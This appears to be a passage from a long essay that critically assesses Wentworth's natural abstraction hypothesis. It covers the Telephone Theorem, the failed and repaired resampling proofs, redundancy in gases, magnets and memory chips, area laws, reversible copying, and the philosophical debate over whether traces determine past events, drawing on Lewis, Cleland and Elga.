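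Wentworth and Lorell attempted part of this in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They claimed to prove that if a latent variable is approximately redundant over two observed variables, redrawing it using only one of them gives a new latent variable that is nearly as redundant. About six weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample in which the approximation error grew more than tenfold.

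Lorell (2025) then gave a new proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which covers mediation as well as redundancy. The failed version measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be very large when one distribution makes an event far too unlikely, even if the event is rare. The new proof uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds one bit. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a model gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the error is about 0.32 bits under Kullback–Leibler and 0.0005 bits under Jensen–Shannon. The new guarantee is therefore weaker where rare events matter. It also covers redrawing a latent variable, whereas Wentworth's original procedure repeatedly redrew the parts of a system.

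### Was the first claim "basically proven"?

In 2022, Wentworth wrote that the low-dimensionality claim was "basically proven", provided that the proofs held up and the loopholes weren't critical. The locality proof has since failed. But Chan, Lang and Jenner have formally proved the Telephone Theorem for chains of discrete or continuous variables, though how much the theorem shows is still disputed.

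Lang called the mathematics "pretty tautological" in a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, though he described this summary as uncharitable. The function fₙ is the probability distribution of the source given the layer, so it already contains everything in the layer that helps predict the source. The rest of the theorem is that a quantity cannot keep falling by large amounts forever if it has to stay above zero. Lang thought Wentworth wanted to replace these distributions with quantities such as pressure, volume or the average of many measurements, but Lang had no idea how to find such quantities in general.

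I think this is mostly right.

In the gas example, the list of energy, molecule count and volume comes from conservation laws that physicists already knew, and the theorem explains only why conserved quantities are the ones to look for. Wentworth argues that this is still a useful hint, because searching for quantities that are equal in neighbouring layers means solving equations, which is much easier than calculating probabilities over every possible state of a large system. Chan, Lang and Jenner are sceptical that the theorem achieves as much as he suggests.

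Lang also objected that the original proof assumed the information becomes constant at some layer, when it might keep falling slowly forever. The later formal proof addresses this by showing that the summaries converge, but it doesn't establish how quickly. How many layers count as a long distance depends on the system. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error instead of 10%, 0.56 bits of information about an initial bit remain after 100 steps and 0.013 after 1,000.

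The argument does limit how many layers can be lossy at finite distances, because the total loss cannot exceed the information at the start. If the first layer has 100 bits about the source, at most 10,000 later layers can each lose 0.01 bits or more. All the others must pass on what they receive almost perfectly. But the lossy layers can be anywhere, so information can stay nearly constant for a long stretch and then disappear.

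Many useful concepts probably depend on information that survives only over limited distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise washes it out long before it reaches another galaxy, so it is irrelevant in the infinite limit. In the discussion under their review, Wentworth agreed that the theory has to cover finite distances. He defended his informal proofs by saying there was little point in formalising the infinite version before finding the right finite one, and later added that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

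### Which summary, and how large?

The theorem concerns what information distant layers contain about one fixed source. Someone choosing what to remember about a nearby object may instead want to predict many distant things, and Lang doubted that the theorem lets her discard anything in that case. For example, if a telephone exchange has 1,000 reliable lines, each carrying a different random bit to a different town, a one-bit summary is enough to predict what any one town receives, but predicting what they all receive takes 1,000 bits. If the resampling theorems hold, they would provide a single summary for every purpose, but that summary could be just as large.

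The summary also depends on how one divides the system into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so each particle's position carries information about the other's. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy can vanish. For instance, if two positions are jointly normal with equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, they share about 2.8 bits of information, while their sum and difference share none.

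Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up, because influences are local, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated regions. Erik Jenner was not fully persuaded, since it seems perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Wentworth's answer works better for choosing regions of space than for choosing variables in general, but his theory may need only regions of space.

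Lang also worried that resampling requires a probability distribution. If the universe contains no real randomness, the distribution reflects what some observer doesn't know, and the resulting abstractions might vary with the observer. In the same discussion, Wentworth said his calculations take place in a "God's eye" model, and that agents inside it can measure only some of its variables. That makes the mathematics well defined but doesn't explain why different agents should share the distribution.

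The most serious gap in the Telephone Theorem is that it does not limit the size of the summary that survives. The theorem holds for a chain that copies a million-bit file without error, where the summary is the entire file, and it does not imply that such cases are unusual. It therefore cannot by itself support the claim that information at a distance is low-dimensional.

Wentworth had hoped to learn more about the form of the summaries from another result, his generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The original theorem concerns independent draws from a distribution with unknown parameters. Under some technical conditions, if a summary of fixed size captures everything the draws reveal about the parameters, however many draws there are, the distribution must belong to the exponential family:

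P(x|θ) = h(x) exp(Σⱼ ηⱼ(θ) gⱼ(x)) / Z(θ).

The bell curve belongs to the exponential family of distributions. Someone estimating its mean and variance needs only the number of draws, their sum and the sum of their squares. Wentworth extended the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem to variables that each interact with only a few others, allowing for a small set of exceptions.

This would make abstractions much easier to compute. A list of probabilities for 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, whereas an exponential-family model needs only a modest number of functions gⱼ and their weights. However, the theorem assumes that a small summary exists, which is what the low-dimensionality claim has to establish. Wentworth's attempt to connect it with resampling also relied on the faulty locality theorem. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof had failed and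 that he thought the connection, as he had stated it, had an 80% chance of being false.

In his reply to their review, Wentworth agreed that "basically proven" had been too strong. He said that his intuitions from physics had led him, for a while, to treat deterministic constraints as though they implied a low dimension. He accepted that he had not shown this and that it is arguably false in general. A gas has only a few conserved quantities that anyone needs to track, but whether other physical systems are similar depends on how they behave.

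## How much of a physical system's information is redundant?

A mole of argon gas at room temperature and ordinary pressure has an entropy of 154.846 joules per kelvin, according to *Argon*, a table of thermochemical data. One bit equals about 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the gas has an entropy of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits, or 27 bits per atom. Someone who knows only the temperature, the pressure and the number of atoms would need this much more information to specify what every atom is doing as precisely as quantum mechanics allows.

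Specifying the temperature to one part in a trillion takes only log₂ 10¹² ≈ 40 bits, which is tiny by comparison. More digits would mean little, because the atoms' energies vary at random. Even measuring the energies of all N atoms would leave a relative error in the temperature of about √(2/(3N)), which is one part in a trillion for a mole.

Most of those 40 bits are redundant. If someone divides the gas into a million equal parts and measures every atom in one part, she can work out the temperature to about one part in a billion, which takes 30 bits. Any other part would give her the same 30 bits, but she would have to measure more of the gas to get the last ten.

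A gas with winds and warm spots needs a longer description, but a map with a million cells and five 40-bit numbers per cell still takes only 2 × 10⁸ bits, about 10⁻¹⁷ of the total. This comparison assumes that nothing else about the gas is redundant, an assumption usually based on chaos.

### What chaos erases

In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth models a gas as billiard balls bouncing in a box. Suppose the balls are 6 cm wide and 60 cm apart. A small error in the first ball's direction makes it hit the second off-centre, and the error in the second ball's direction is about ten times larger. An initial error of a billionth of a radian grows to about a radian in nine collisions, after which the direction is unpredictable. Setting the initial direction ten times more precisely makes only one more collision predictable.

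Wentworth describes the same process in terms of digits. A ball's position is a real number with endless decimal places, and with each collision, later digits begin to affect where the balls go. Before long, their positions depend on digits that nobody measured. The laws of motion are deterministic and reversible, so they preserve the original information, but it becomes information about how the measurable digits relate to the unmeasurable ones. Similarly, someone can know that two hidden coins match without knowing how either landed.

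Collisions between gas molecules do not change the gas's total energy, so a 1% error in the energy remains a 1% error. The best long-range forecast therefore uses the energy and the other conserved quantities, and treats every state compatible with them as equally likely. Wentworth argues that a superintelligence would forecast the gas the same way, since its measurements would also have limited precision.

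Physicists have good evidence for this picture but no complete proof. *Kinetic Theory of Dynamical Systems* outlines how to calculate the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, roughly the rate at which unmeasured digits come to matter, for a thin gas of hard spheres. The calculation adds up the growth rates of small errors in every direction in which they grow, and indicates that chaos persists however large the gas is. But it assumes that the gas eventually visits all the states its energy allows, which nobody had proved.

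How long the erasing takes depends on what is being predicted. The question *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* concerns a mole of argon in a box one metre on each side. A forecaster knows the exact position and velocity of every atom, except that one atom's position is uncertain by an ångström, less than the atom's width. She must predict which half of the box will contain more atoms 20 seconds later. The person asking expected her to be right at most 51% of the time, because the atoms collide so often and sound waves have plenty of time to die away. Someone else expected more than 99.999%.

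Both are probably wrong. Each atom collides more than a billion times in 20 seconds, so predicting its path is hopeless. But estimates from argon's viscosity and heat conduction suggest that the longest sound wave in the box loses only about 12% of its amplitude in that time, if the walls reflect atoms perfectly. The largest pattern of warm and cool regions loses about 15%. By tracking these two patterns, the forecaster should pick the fuller half about 80% of the time. Chaos eventually erases everything except conserved quantities, but those quantities can take a long time to spread evenly.

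### Functions that tolerate missing inputs

Wentworth thinks extreme sensitivity is the normal case and chaos is one example of it. A function with a million input bits and one output bit can be chosen at random by tossing a coin to set the output for each possible input. Suppose a forecaster knows the entire function and all but 50 of the input bits.

The 50 missing bits leave 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possibilities. The outputs for these are independent coin tosses, so almost exactly half of them are 1. The proportion typically differs from one half by about 1.5 parts in 100 million, which gives the forecaster about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits of information about the output. Even with only one input bit missing, she loses half a bit of information about the output on average.

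A majority vote, by contrast, is easy to predict when a few votes are missing. If each of a million people votes at random, a forecaster who has seen all but 50 of the votes can still name the winner 99.8% of the time. Wentworth recalls a result that weighted votes are, in a specific sense, the least sensitive functions of this kind.

The value of an insensitive function is weakly redundant over its inputs, so Wentworth is arguing that weakly redundant quantities are extremely rare among all the quantities one could calculate. If useful concepts have to work when some information is missing, almost none of these quantities can be useful concepts.

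However, the functions found in nature are not random. Writing down a random function of a million bits would take 2^1,000,000 bits, whereas physicists can write the laws of motion on a page. Most questions people ask about the world are also much simpler than a random function.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. If the second half million bits were instead a copy of the first half million, and 50 randomly chosen bits were missing, the forecaster would have about a 99.9% chance of having a copy of every missing bit. She could then calculate the output of any function. The argument therefore applies to systems with little redundancy, but it can't establish that a given system has little.

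### Conserved but not redundant

A commenter under Wentworth's essay objected that a quantity can be conserved without being insensitive. For example, if the laws of physics turned over a random but always even number of coins in a long row of fair coins at every moment, the number of heads would always stay odd or always stay even. Yet someone who saw all the coins except one would have no information about this parity, for the same reason that four memory cells give no information about the parity of five.

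The parity of the row fails both conditions for a natural latent. It is not redundant, because computing it requires every coin. It also fails mediation. The coins at any one time are independent, but given the parity, all but one of them together determine the remaining one.

Another reader replied that parity plays the same role for the coins as energy does for the gas, and that a natural way of describing the world need not consist of natural latents. The reply is partly right about forecasting, because anyone who knows the parity can rule out half of the possible future rows. But an observer who sees only part of the row can't learn the parity, and couldn't use it either, because it helps only with predictions about the whole row.

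Real gases also have quantities like this. The number of atoms in a sealed box is constant, and writing it exactly for a mole takes 79 binary digits. Counting the atoms in one half of the box gives an estimate of the total to within about 8 × 10¹¹, which is enough for roughly the first 40 digits. The remaining digits are just as constant, but finding them requires counting every atom.

Energy per atom is redundant because the total is a sum of many similar contributions, so a sample gives a good estimate, and because collisions have spread the energy evenly through the box. Conservation alone would not make it redundant. If a hot flask and a cold flask are both sealed and insulated, each keeps its energy, but measuring one gives no information about the other.

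### What a boundary can carry

Locality limits shared information even without chaos. In *Area laws in quantum systems*, Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues (2007) considered a grid of sites in thermal equilibrium, where each site interacts only with nearby sites. They divided the grid into a region A and the rest, B. Let ∂A be the sites in A that interact directly with sites in B, and ∂B the sites in B that interact directly with sites in A.

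In a classical system, ∂A is a Markov blanket between the interior of A and everything outside, which gives

I(A;B) = I(∂A;∂B) ≤ H(∂A) ≤ |∂A| log₂ d,

where |∂A| is the number of boundary sites and d is the number of states each site can have. Physicists call a limit of this kind an area law, because it grows with a region's surface instead of its volume.

A cube with 1,000 sites on each side and one bit per site can hold a billion bits. If only nearest neighbours interact, the cube can share at most about 0.6% of that capacity with the rest of the grid, because its outer layer has 1,000³ − 998³ = 5,988,008 sites. The limit is 5.9% for a cube with 100 sites on each side and 49% for one with ten. A centimetre cube of a typical crystal has about 30 million atoms along each edge, so the limit is about two parts in ten million.

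These percentages compare shared information with capacity, and the actual entropy may be much lower than the capacity. If all the sites in the grid always held the same random bit, the cube's entropy would be one bit, and the cube would share 100% of that entropy.

Quantum systems need a different argument, because knowing the boundary no longer makes the two sides independent in general. Wolf and colleagues used the fact that a system in equilibrium minimises its free energy, which is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy. They compared the real state with an imaginary one in which each region has the same internal state as before but the two are uncorrelated. The imaginary state has more entropy, by exactly the mutual information between the regions. Since it cannot have a lower free energy than the real state, it must also have more energy. The only energy that can differ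 is in the interactions across the boundary. When sites interact in pairs, this gives

I(A;B) ≤ 2β‖h‖ |∂A|,

where β is the inverse temperature and ‖h‖ is the strength of the strongest interaction across the boundary. The result is in natural units of information, each worth about 1.44 bits. If the strongest interaction has about the same energy as the typical thermal energy, each boundary site can contribute at most 2.9 bits. The limit rises as the temperature falls, so a cold quantum system may share more information per boundary site than any classical system with the same number of states.

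The law is very general, but *Quantum many-body systems in thermal equilibrium* (2022) points out that a bound holding at every temperature cannot be used to detect what happens at particular ones, such as when a material suddenly becomes magnetic.

The requirement of equilibrium is a more serious restriction. *Area law violation for the mutual information in a nonequilibrium steady state* (2013) reports a system that violates the law in a steady state out of equilibrium. More ordinary systems can violate it too. For example, two libraries on opposite sides of a city can hold the same million books, because even though only so many books can cross a library's walls in a day, they accumulate over years of deliveries.

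### Shared information is an upper limit

Even where the area law holds, it limits shared information, of which redundant information may be only a small part. If Λ is strongly redundant over regions A and B, with an allowance of ε bits, then

H(Λ) ≤ I(A;B) + 2ε.

The limit gets tighter with more regions. *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy* (2024) notes that the exact common information of several variables cannot exceed the mutual information between any two of them. A single distant pair that shares very little information therefore rules out a large redundant variable, even if neighbouring regions share a great deal.

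Shared information can also be much larger than redundant information. If each site on the surface of the cube matches the site just outside it, and the six million pairs are independent, the cube shares six million bits with its surroundings. But each bit is in only two places, and an observer a few sites further out cannot read any of them.

*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) explains that collecting more samples doesn't make the exact Gács–Körner definition robust to noise. Even if two people each see a long series of noisy readings and can process the whole series at once, they cannot extract exactly matching results at any positive rate.

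### One bit in a magnet

The Ising model shows how a redundant bit can appear as a system cools. In two dimensions, it is a grid of spins that each point up or down, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. At high temperatures, thermal motion keeps the grid disordered. Below a critical temperature of about 2.27, in units of the interaction strength, most of the spins in a large grid point the same way. If no outside field favours either direction, up and down are equally likely, so the majority direction is one random bit.

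Every region of the cold magnet has this bit. The standard formula for an infinite grid gives the average magnetisation at temperature T as

m = (1 − sinh⁻⁴(2/T))^(1/8).

At T = 2.0, m is about 0.91, so a single spin points in the majority direction with probability (1 + m)/2, or about 96%. Observing one spin therefore gives about 0.74 bits of information about the direction. A majority vote among nine spins that are far apart is wrong about once in 50,000 times. Any patch with more than a few dozen spins does almost as well.

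Above the critical temperature, a large grid has no majority direction. Neighbouring spins still tend to agree, but this tendency fades exponentially with distance, so distant regions share almost no information.

The redundant bit, the direction of magnetisation, is a tiny part of the magnet's information even when the magnet is cold. At T = 2.0, the entropy is about 0.22 bits per spin, so a grid of a million spins has about 220,000 bits. Most of these specify which spins point against the magnetisation, and an observer can learn about those spins only by looking at or near them.

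Wilms, Troyer and Verstraete (2010), in *Mutual information in classical spin models*, calculated the mutual information between two parts of a two-dimensional Ising magnet, combining numerical approximations with random sampling. They found that it peaks above the critical temperature, where the magnet has no overall direction and so no single bit shared across the whole grid. Mutual information includes all the local agreement across the cut between the two parts, which can be much larger than one bit. Measuring how much two adjacent halves share is therefore a poor way to find redundancy.

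### Critical points and computer chips

At the critical temperature, there is no clear line between local and distant information. The correlation between two spins falls as the distance to the power −1/4, so a tenfold increase in distance reduces it by only 44%. The grid contains patches of mostly aligned spins, with smaller patches of opposite spins inside them, and so on at every scale. Two large regions can share information that no small patch in either of them would provide. How much information counts as redundant depends on the size of the parts and how far apart they are.

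*Mutual information in interacting spin systems* (2013) found that critical points affect mutual information. In classical spins on a grid, the rate at which mutual information changes with temperature becomes infinite at the critical point, although mutual information peaks at a different temperature. In quantum models where every spin interacts with every other, mutual information grows logarithmically without limit at a continuous transition, but not at an abrupt one. These models have no distant parts, so locality does not limit how much information their parts share.

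Computer chips are a hard case for the opposite reason, since engineers choose what the chip preserves. A reader of *Computing Natural Abstractions: Linear Approximation*, Wentworth's report on his simulations, commented that designed systems often have little noise or redundancy. A memory chip can keep billions of bits for as long as anyone needs them and send any of them around the world. Chaos does not erase these bits, and no short summary can replace them because they are unrelated.

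Whether those bits are redundant depends on the definition and on the choice of parts. Server memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data to correct any single-bit error. All 64 data bits are then weakly redundant over the 72, because any 71 of the 72 are enough to reconstruct them. No single bit determines the rest of the data, so the 64 bits are far from strongly redundant. But at a smaller scale, a typical memory cell holds its bit as a charge of many thousands of electrons, and measuring half the charge would usually be enough to read it.

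Wentworth replied that a designer who cares about some quantity will arrange the system so that information about it is available wherever she needs it. This seems right for a clock signal, which every part of a chip receives, but it is less clear for stored data, which most parts never need. In his interview on AXRP, he considered a house with an antenna that beams out an episode of *The Simpsons* in one direction. Receivers anywhere in the cone of air covered by the beam could pick up the whole episode, but receivers outside it could not. A large amount of information can therefore be highly redundant within one region and absent from the rest of the world.

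### How many variables do distant regions share?

Wentworth tried to answer this question by simulating a random network of 50,000 variables in a plane, each connected only to its neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables that directly influenced it, plus independent, normally distributed noise. This is a reasonable model of a solid object whose pieces push on one another while heat moves them randomly.

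Wentworth then chose two distant neighbourhoods, with 109 and 129 variables, and calculated the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in the other. Singular value decomposition splits this table of covariances into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. The number of patterns with a strength above zero is the number of summary variables needed to predict one neighbourhood from the other. He found at most seven, and probably only three, since the weaker ones were within numerical error.

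When he compared the first neighbourhood with a third one, he again got about three. The two strongest summary variables were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. The same summary was therefore useful in two places, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

The boundary could not explain this result, because as Wentworth widened a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary kept growing while the number of summary variables stayed about the same. The area law gives a limit that grows with the boundary, and at a distance the summary was far below that limit.

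Slides for a talk on the same work, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, list patterns whose strengths fall from 598,000 to 121 and then to 0.19. These numbers measure covariance and do not translate directly into bits. A pattern with a small covariance can still provide a lot of information if the variables that carry it have little noise. Some of the patterns that Wentworth counted as zero may also be real but too weak for the computer to resolve.

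The results also depend on the layout of the network. In random networks that ignore distance, where any two variables are only a few steps apart, Wentworth needed ten or twelve summary variables, and different neighbourhoods agreed on them only some of the time. This fits the idea that distance removes most of the information. Wentworth thinks these networks are a poor model of physical space, where most things are far apart.

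When the network's connections are weak, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and when they are strong, one pattern dominates the whole network. Wentworth chose a strength on the border between the two, reasoning that if short summaries exist there, they should exist everywhere. This was a sensible way to make the test difficult, but a few runs of one kind of network cannot establish the general claim.

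One reader asked whether studying a single neighbourhood would reveal the same variables, without comparing it with a distant one. Wentworth expected that it would, if the neighbourhood was large enough to contain several well-separated parts. Information that travels between those parts is also likely to travel beyond them, while most other information fades before it reaches the edge. This links information at a distance to redundancy. A small neighbourhood, however, may have strong internal patterns that matter nowhere else.

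Chaos is the larger problem. Wentworth had hoped to extend the method by treating a complicated system as approximately linear in each small region of its possible states, but *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* reports that this failed. A linear approximation can show how quickly nearby trajectories separate, but whether they later loop back and mix depends on what happens outside the region, so nobody can tell which information chaos will erase from small regions alone. The simulations are therefore much weaker evidence about gases or weather than about solids and other systems with small, smooth disturbances.

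### A share of what?

One way to measure redundancy is as a fraction of all the bits in the system. That fraction is tiny in argon, the cold magnet and even a memory chip. A gram of silicon at room temperature has an entropy of about 7 × 10²² bits, so a terabyte of data stored on it would be only about one part in ten billion. By this measure, the claim that most physical information is not redundant looks secure for ordinary matter, because nearly all of that information is about the motion of individual atoms.

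A summary can contain a small share of a system's information and still be very long. If a summary of a mole of atoms had one variable for every trillion atoms, it would satisfy the low-dimensionality claim in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* but still have about 600 billion variables. Nobody could hold all of them in mind, and different minds could easily keep different ones.

The other option is to count only the information that helps predict distant parts of the system, and ask how much of it is available in many places. Suppose someone starts with only a rough idea of the temperature and density of a tank of still argon, and takes two widely separated samples of 10¹⁸ atoms each. Each sample has about 3 × 10¹⁹ bits of entropy, but the two share only about 60 bits, roughly 30 for the temperature and 30 for the density. Almost any other sample of that size would supply the same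 60 bits, so by this measure nearly all the relevant information in the gas is redundant. In the telephone exchange with 1,000 lines, almost none of the relevant information is redundant, because each bit is available only at the exchange, along one line and in one town.

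## How can copies arise if physical laws conserve information?

Physicists usually model an isolated system with reversible laws, under which its exact state at one moment fixes its state at every earlier and later moment. Different states can't merge into one, and one state can't split into several, so the entropy of the whole system stays constant. Yet physical processes copy information all the time. A printer turns one file into thousands of newspapers, and a cell copies its DNA before it divides.

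Physical laws can conserve information and still allow copies because they conserve the entropy of the whole system, while redundancy depends on how its parts are related. Suppose five memory cells hold one random bit. Their joint entropy is one bit whether the first cell holds the bit and the others are set to 0, or all five hold copies. A reversible law can therefore copy the bit into the other four cells, provided they all start at 0.

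### The smallest copier

The simplest example has two cells, a and b, and one rule:

(a, b) → (a, a XOR b).

The rule leaves a alone and flips b if a is 1. It takes 00 to 00, 01 to 01, 10 to 11, and 11 to 10. No two starting states lead to the same result, so the rule is reversible. If b starts at 0, it ends up equal to a, and there are now two copies of a. (The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies every possible quantum state, but it allows this one, which copies only whether a is 0 or 1.)

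If b starts as a random bit, the rule leaves no copy of a, because the new b is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a is. Someone who knew the old value of b could still work out a by checking whether b had flipped. *The Objective past of a quantum universe* (Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak, 2016) describes a quantum version in which the random cell starts out matched with a third cell. Afterwards the two cells still match if a is 0 and differ if a is 1, but neither alone gives any information about a, so the copier has produced synergistic rather than redundant information.

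Between these extremes, a cell whose starting value is partly random ends up holding a partly reliable copy. If b has a 10% chance of starting at 1, its final value has a 10% chance of differing from a.

There is a general limit for any number n of two-state cells. The sum of the cells' separate entropies minus their joint entropy measures how strongly they are correlated, and it is zero only if they are all independent. Since no cell can have more than one bit of entropy,

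Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ n − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

A reversible law cannot change the joint entropy, so the right-hand side stays equal to the cells' spare capacity at the start. If every cell starts out random and independent, that spare capacity is zero, and no reversible law can make one cell a copy of another.

Spare capacity isn't enough, because the law also has to make copies. The rule (a, b) → (b, a) is reversible too, but it only swaps the two cells. If b starts blank, the bit moves from a to b and there is still only one copy. The copying rule can also undo a copy, because it resets b to 0 if the two cells already match.

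### Filling a register

A longer machine shows what happens when the blank cells run out. Suppose the source is four bits and the register is a row of eight cells, all starting at 0. At each step, the machine copies the source's last bit to the front of the register, which shifts the register's bits along one place and pushes out the bit at the far end. The machine then XORs that bit with the source's last bit and moves the result to the front of the source.

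As long as only 0s fall off the end, the XOR changes nothing. The source just rotates, and every four steps it returns to its original order and the register gains a copy. If the word is 1011, the machine goes through these states:

| Steps | Source | Register | Copies of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1011 | 0000 0000 | 1 |
| 4 | 1011 | 1011 0000 | 2 |
| 8 | 1011 | 1011 1011 | 3 |
| 12 | 0000 | 1011 1011 | 2 |
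| 16 | 1011 | 0000 1011 | 2 |
| 20 | 0000 | 1011 0000 | 1 |
| 24 | 0000 | 0000 1011 | 1 |
| 28 | 1011 | 0000 0000 | 1 |

After eight steps the register is full. From then on, bits of the old copies fall off the end and interfere with the source, and the number of copies drops. After 28 steps the machine returns to its initial state. Every reversible system with a finite number of states must eventually do this, but it can take a very long time. A register of a million cells would hold 250,000 copies of the word by the time it filled up.

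If the register starts with random bits, the word still enters it during the first four steps, but random bits fall off the end at the same time and scramble the source. The machine has then moved the word instead of copying it, so there is never a second copy.

### Lewis on traces

The laws are reversible, so they also allow the machine to run backwards, merging copies and leaving blank cells. The laws therefore can't explain why records accumulate over time, or why people find footprints of past walks but not of future ones.

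*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) describes this difference between past and future in terms close to the definition of redundancy. The philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain why the future would be different if people acted differently now, while the past would be the same. In his main example, Richard Nixon presses the nuclear button, but a tiny miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. The press still leaves a fingerprint on the button, a click on a tape, a slightly warmer wire, a memory in Nixon's head and light waves leaving through the window. To make the world exactly as it would have been without the press, someone would have to remove each of these traces separately, and by different means. Preventing the press might take only a few extra nerve signals.

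Lewis defines a determinant of a fact as a minimal set of conditions at one time that, given the laws, guarantees the fact. Under deterministic laws, every fact has at least one determinant at every other time, which is just the conservation of information. Lewis also claims that "very many simultaneous disjoint combinations of traces" each determine the same past event. He calls this the asymmetry of overdetermination because it is rare for several present causes to each guarantee the same future event, as two bullets do when they pierce a victim's heart at once.

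If combinations of traces count as the parts of the system, Lewis's claim is that past events are strongly redundant with no allowance for error. He doesn't claim that every trace is enough on its own. A fingerprint could be forged, but a combination might also include evidence that nobody nearby had the means to forge it.

Lewis did not think this asymmetry had to hold everywhere. A world with only one atom would lack it, and he allowed that in our world it might hold only in our region of space and time. He also regretted that he couldn't connect it with entropy.

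### Volcanoes and dinosaurs

The philosopher Carol Cleland used Lewis's idea to defend sciences such as geology and palaeontology. Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, had argued that claims about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, replied that historical scientists can instead rely on the many traces that past events leave. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, pumice, basalt and clouds of gas, and a geologist can infer the eruption from a tiny fraction of this material. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because the absence of any one of many conditions could prevent it.

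According to *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002), this is why historical scientists propose several rival explanations and then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains much better than the others. If events leave many informative traces, scientists have a good chance of finding a smoking gun.

Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (Cleland, 2011) describes how Luis and Walter Alvarez found 30 times as much iridium in the clay from the end of the Cretaceous as in the limestone on either side. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids and deep inside the Earth, so either a meteorite impact or volcanic eruptions could explain the finding. Geologists then found quartz grains in the same clay with a pattern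 of fractures known only from meteor craters and nuclear test sites, which favoured an impact. They also needed fossils to connect the impact with the extinction. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant right up to the clay and then gives way to fern spores, as expected after a sudden catastrophe.

This fits Lewis's claim about combinations of traces better than the idea that every trace records the whole event, because the iridium alone was consistent with two explanations. The end-Permian extinctions have been harder to explain. In 2002, Cleland cited a growing number of scientists who blamed an asteroid for them. By 2011 she called them "still mysterious", and better dating had shown that what looked like one event was two, about ten million years apart. An event can leave plenty of evidence that it happened without leaving readable evidence of its cause. Lewis expected most traces to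 be too small or scattered for any detective to read, so even if his claim is true, it doesn't guarantee that historical scientists can find the evidence they need.

### An egg that nobody cracked

Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argued that traces do not determine past events. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. The laws of physics allow the same process in reverse. If every particle's velocity were reversed at 8:05, the egg would uncook, and vibrations in the pan and air would converge on it and throw it back up into its shell.

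The reversed process depends on a very precise arrangement of molecules. Among all the microscopic states that look like a cooked egg in a pan, those that lead to the egg leaping into its shell occupy a very small volume, scattered in tiny specks and thin strands. Almost any state close to one of them leads to an egg that stays in the pan and cools. Elga therefore argues that moving a few molecules in the pan would prevent the leap. Those molecules would knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance would spread, and the converging waves would never form.

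If we take the actual state of the world at 8:05, move those few molecules, and use the laws to work out what must have happened earlier, we find that the egg stays in the pan, cools and rots as we go back in time. In the ordinary direction of time, this means that a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan long ago, gradually became fresh, warmed up, and by 8:05 looked exactly like an egg that someone had just cooked. Gretta never cracked the egg, although she remembers doing so and a neighbour has a videotape of it.

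This history is extremely improbable, but it violates no physical law. Its state at 8:05 contains all the traces that Lewis would list, including the lack of any sign of forgery. So even all the traces together fall far short of guaranteeing that the event happened. Elga gives plausible reasons to think the reversed process is this sensitive, but doesn't strictly prove it. He says the sensitivity depends on how strongly the parts of the system affect one another, and he expects it in many ordinary processes, such as milk mixing into coffee or glass shattering.

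### What a blank past adds

The copier helps show how much of Lewis's claim holds. Suppose a fair bit a acts on nine separate cells by the copying rule, and all nine then read 1. The cells may have started blank and accurately copied a 1, or they may have started at 1 and stayed there because a was 0. The laws allow both histories, so the nine records do not determine a.

But if each cell independently had a 90% chance of starting blank, the odds that a was 1 are 9⁹ to 1, or nearly 400 million to 1. If the cells started out random, the odds are even, and adding more cells would not improve them. The odds multiply like this only if the starting states are independent. If the cells usually start blank but all start at 1 together one time in a thousand, the odds stay at 999 to 1 however many records there are. A forger who plants all of the evidence creates this kind of correlation.

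Cleland had already allowed for this weaker, probabilistic version in 2001, when she wrote of "(quasi) overdetermination", in which small collections of traces make an event highly probable. Her account of historical science seems to need nothing stronger, since geologists don't claim to have ruled out improbable events such as slime turning into fresh eggs. The weaker version also fits her example, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, of a stone dropped into a pond. A short stretch of the ripples is enough to locate the splash, but only if the pond was fairly still beforehand.

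Something therefore has to make blank cells and still ponds likely. In *Time and Chance*, Albert proposes that a law of nature does this, though not a law of motion. He calls it the past hypothesis, and in its usual form it is the claim that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. According to *A Non Idealised Account of Records*, Albert thinks that people learn from records by a process like measurement, which he distinguishes from calculating the past from the present state alone. In the copier, for example, a reader needs to know both the present value of b and that b was blank earlier. Philosophers call that earlier condition the record's ready state.

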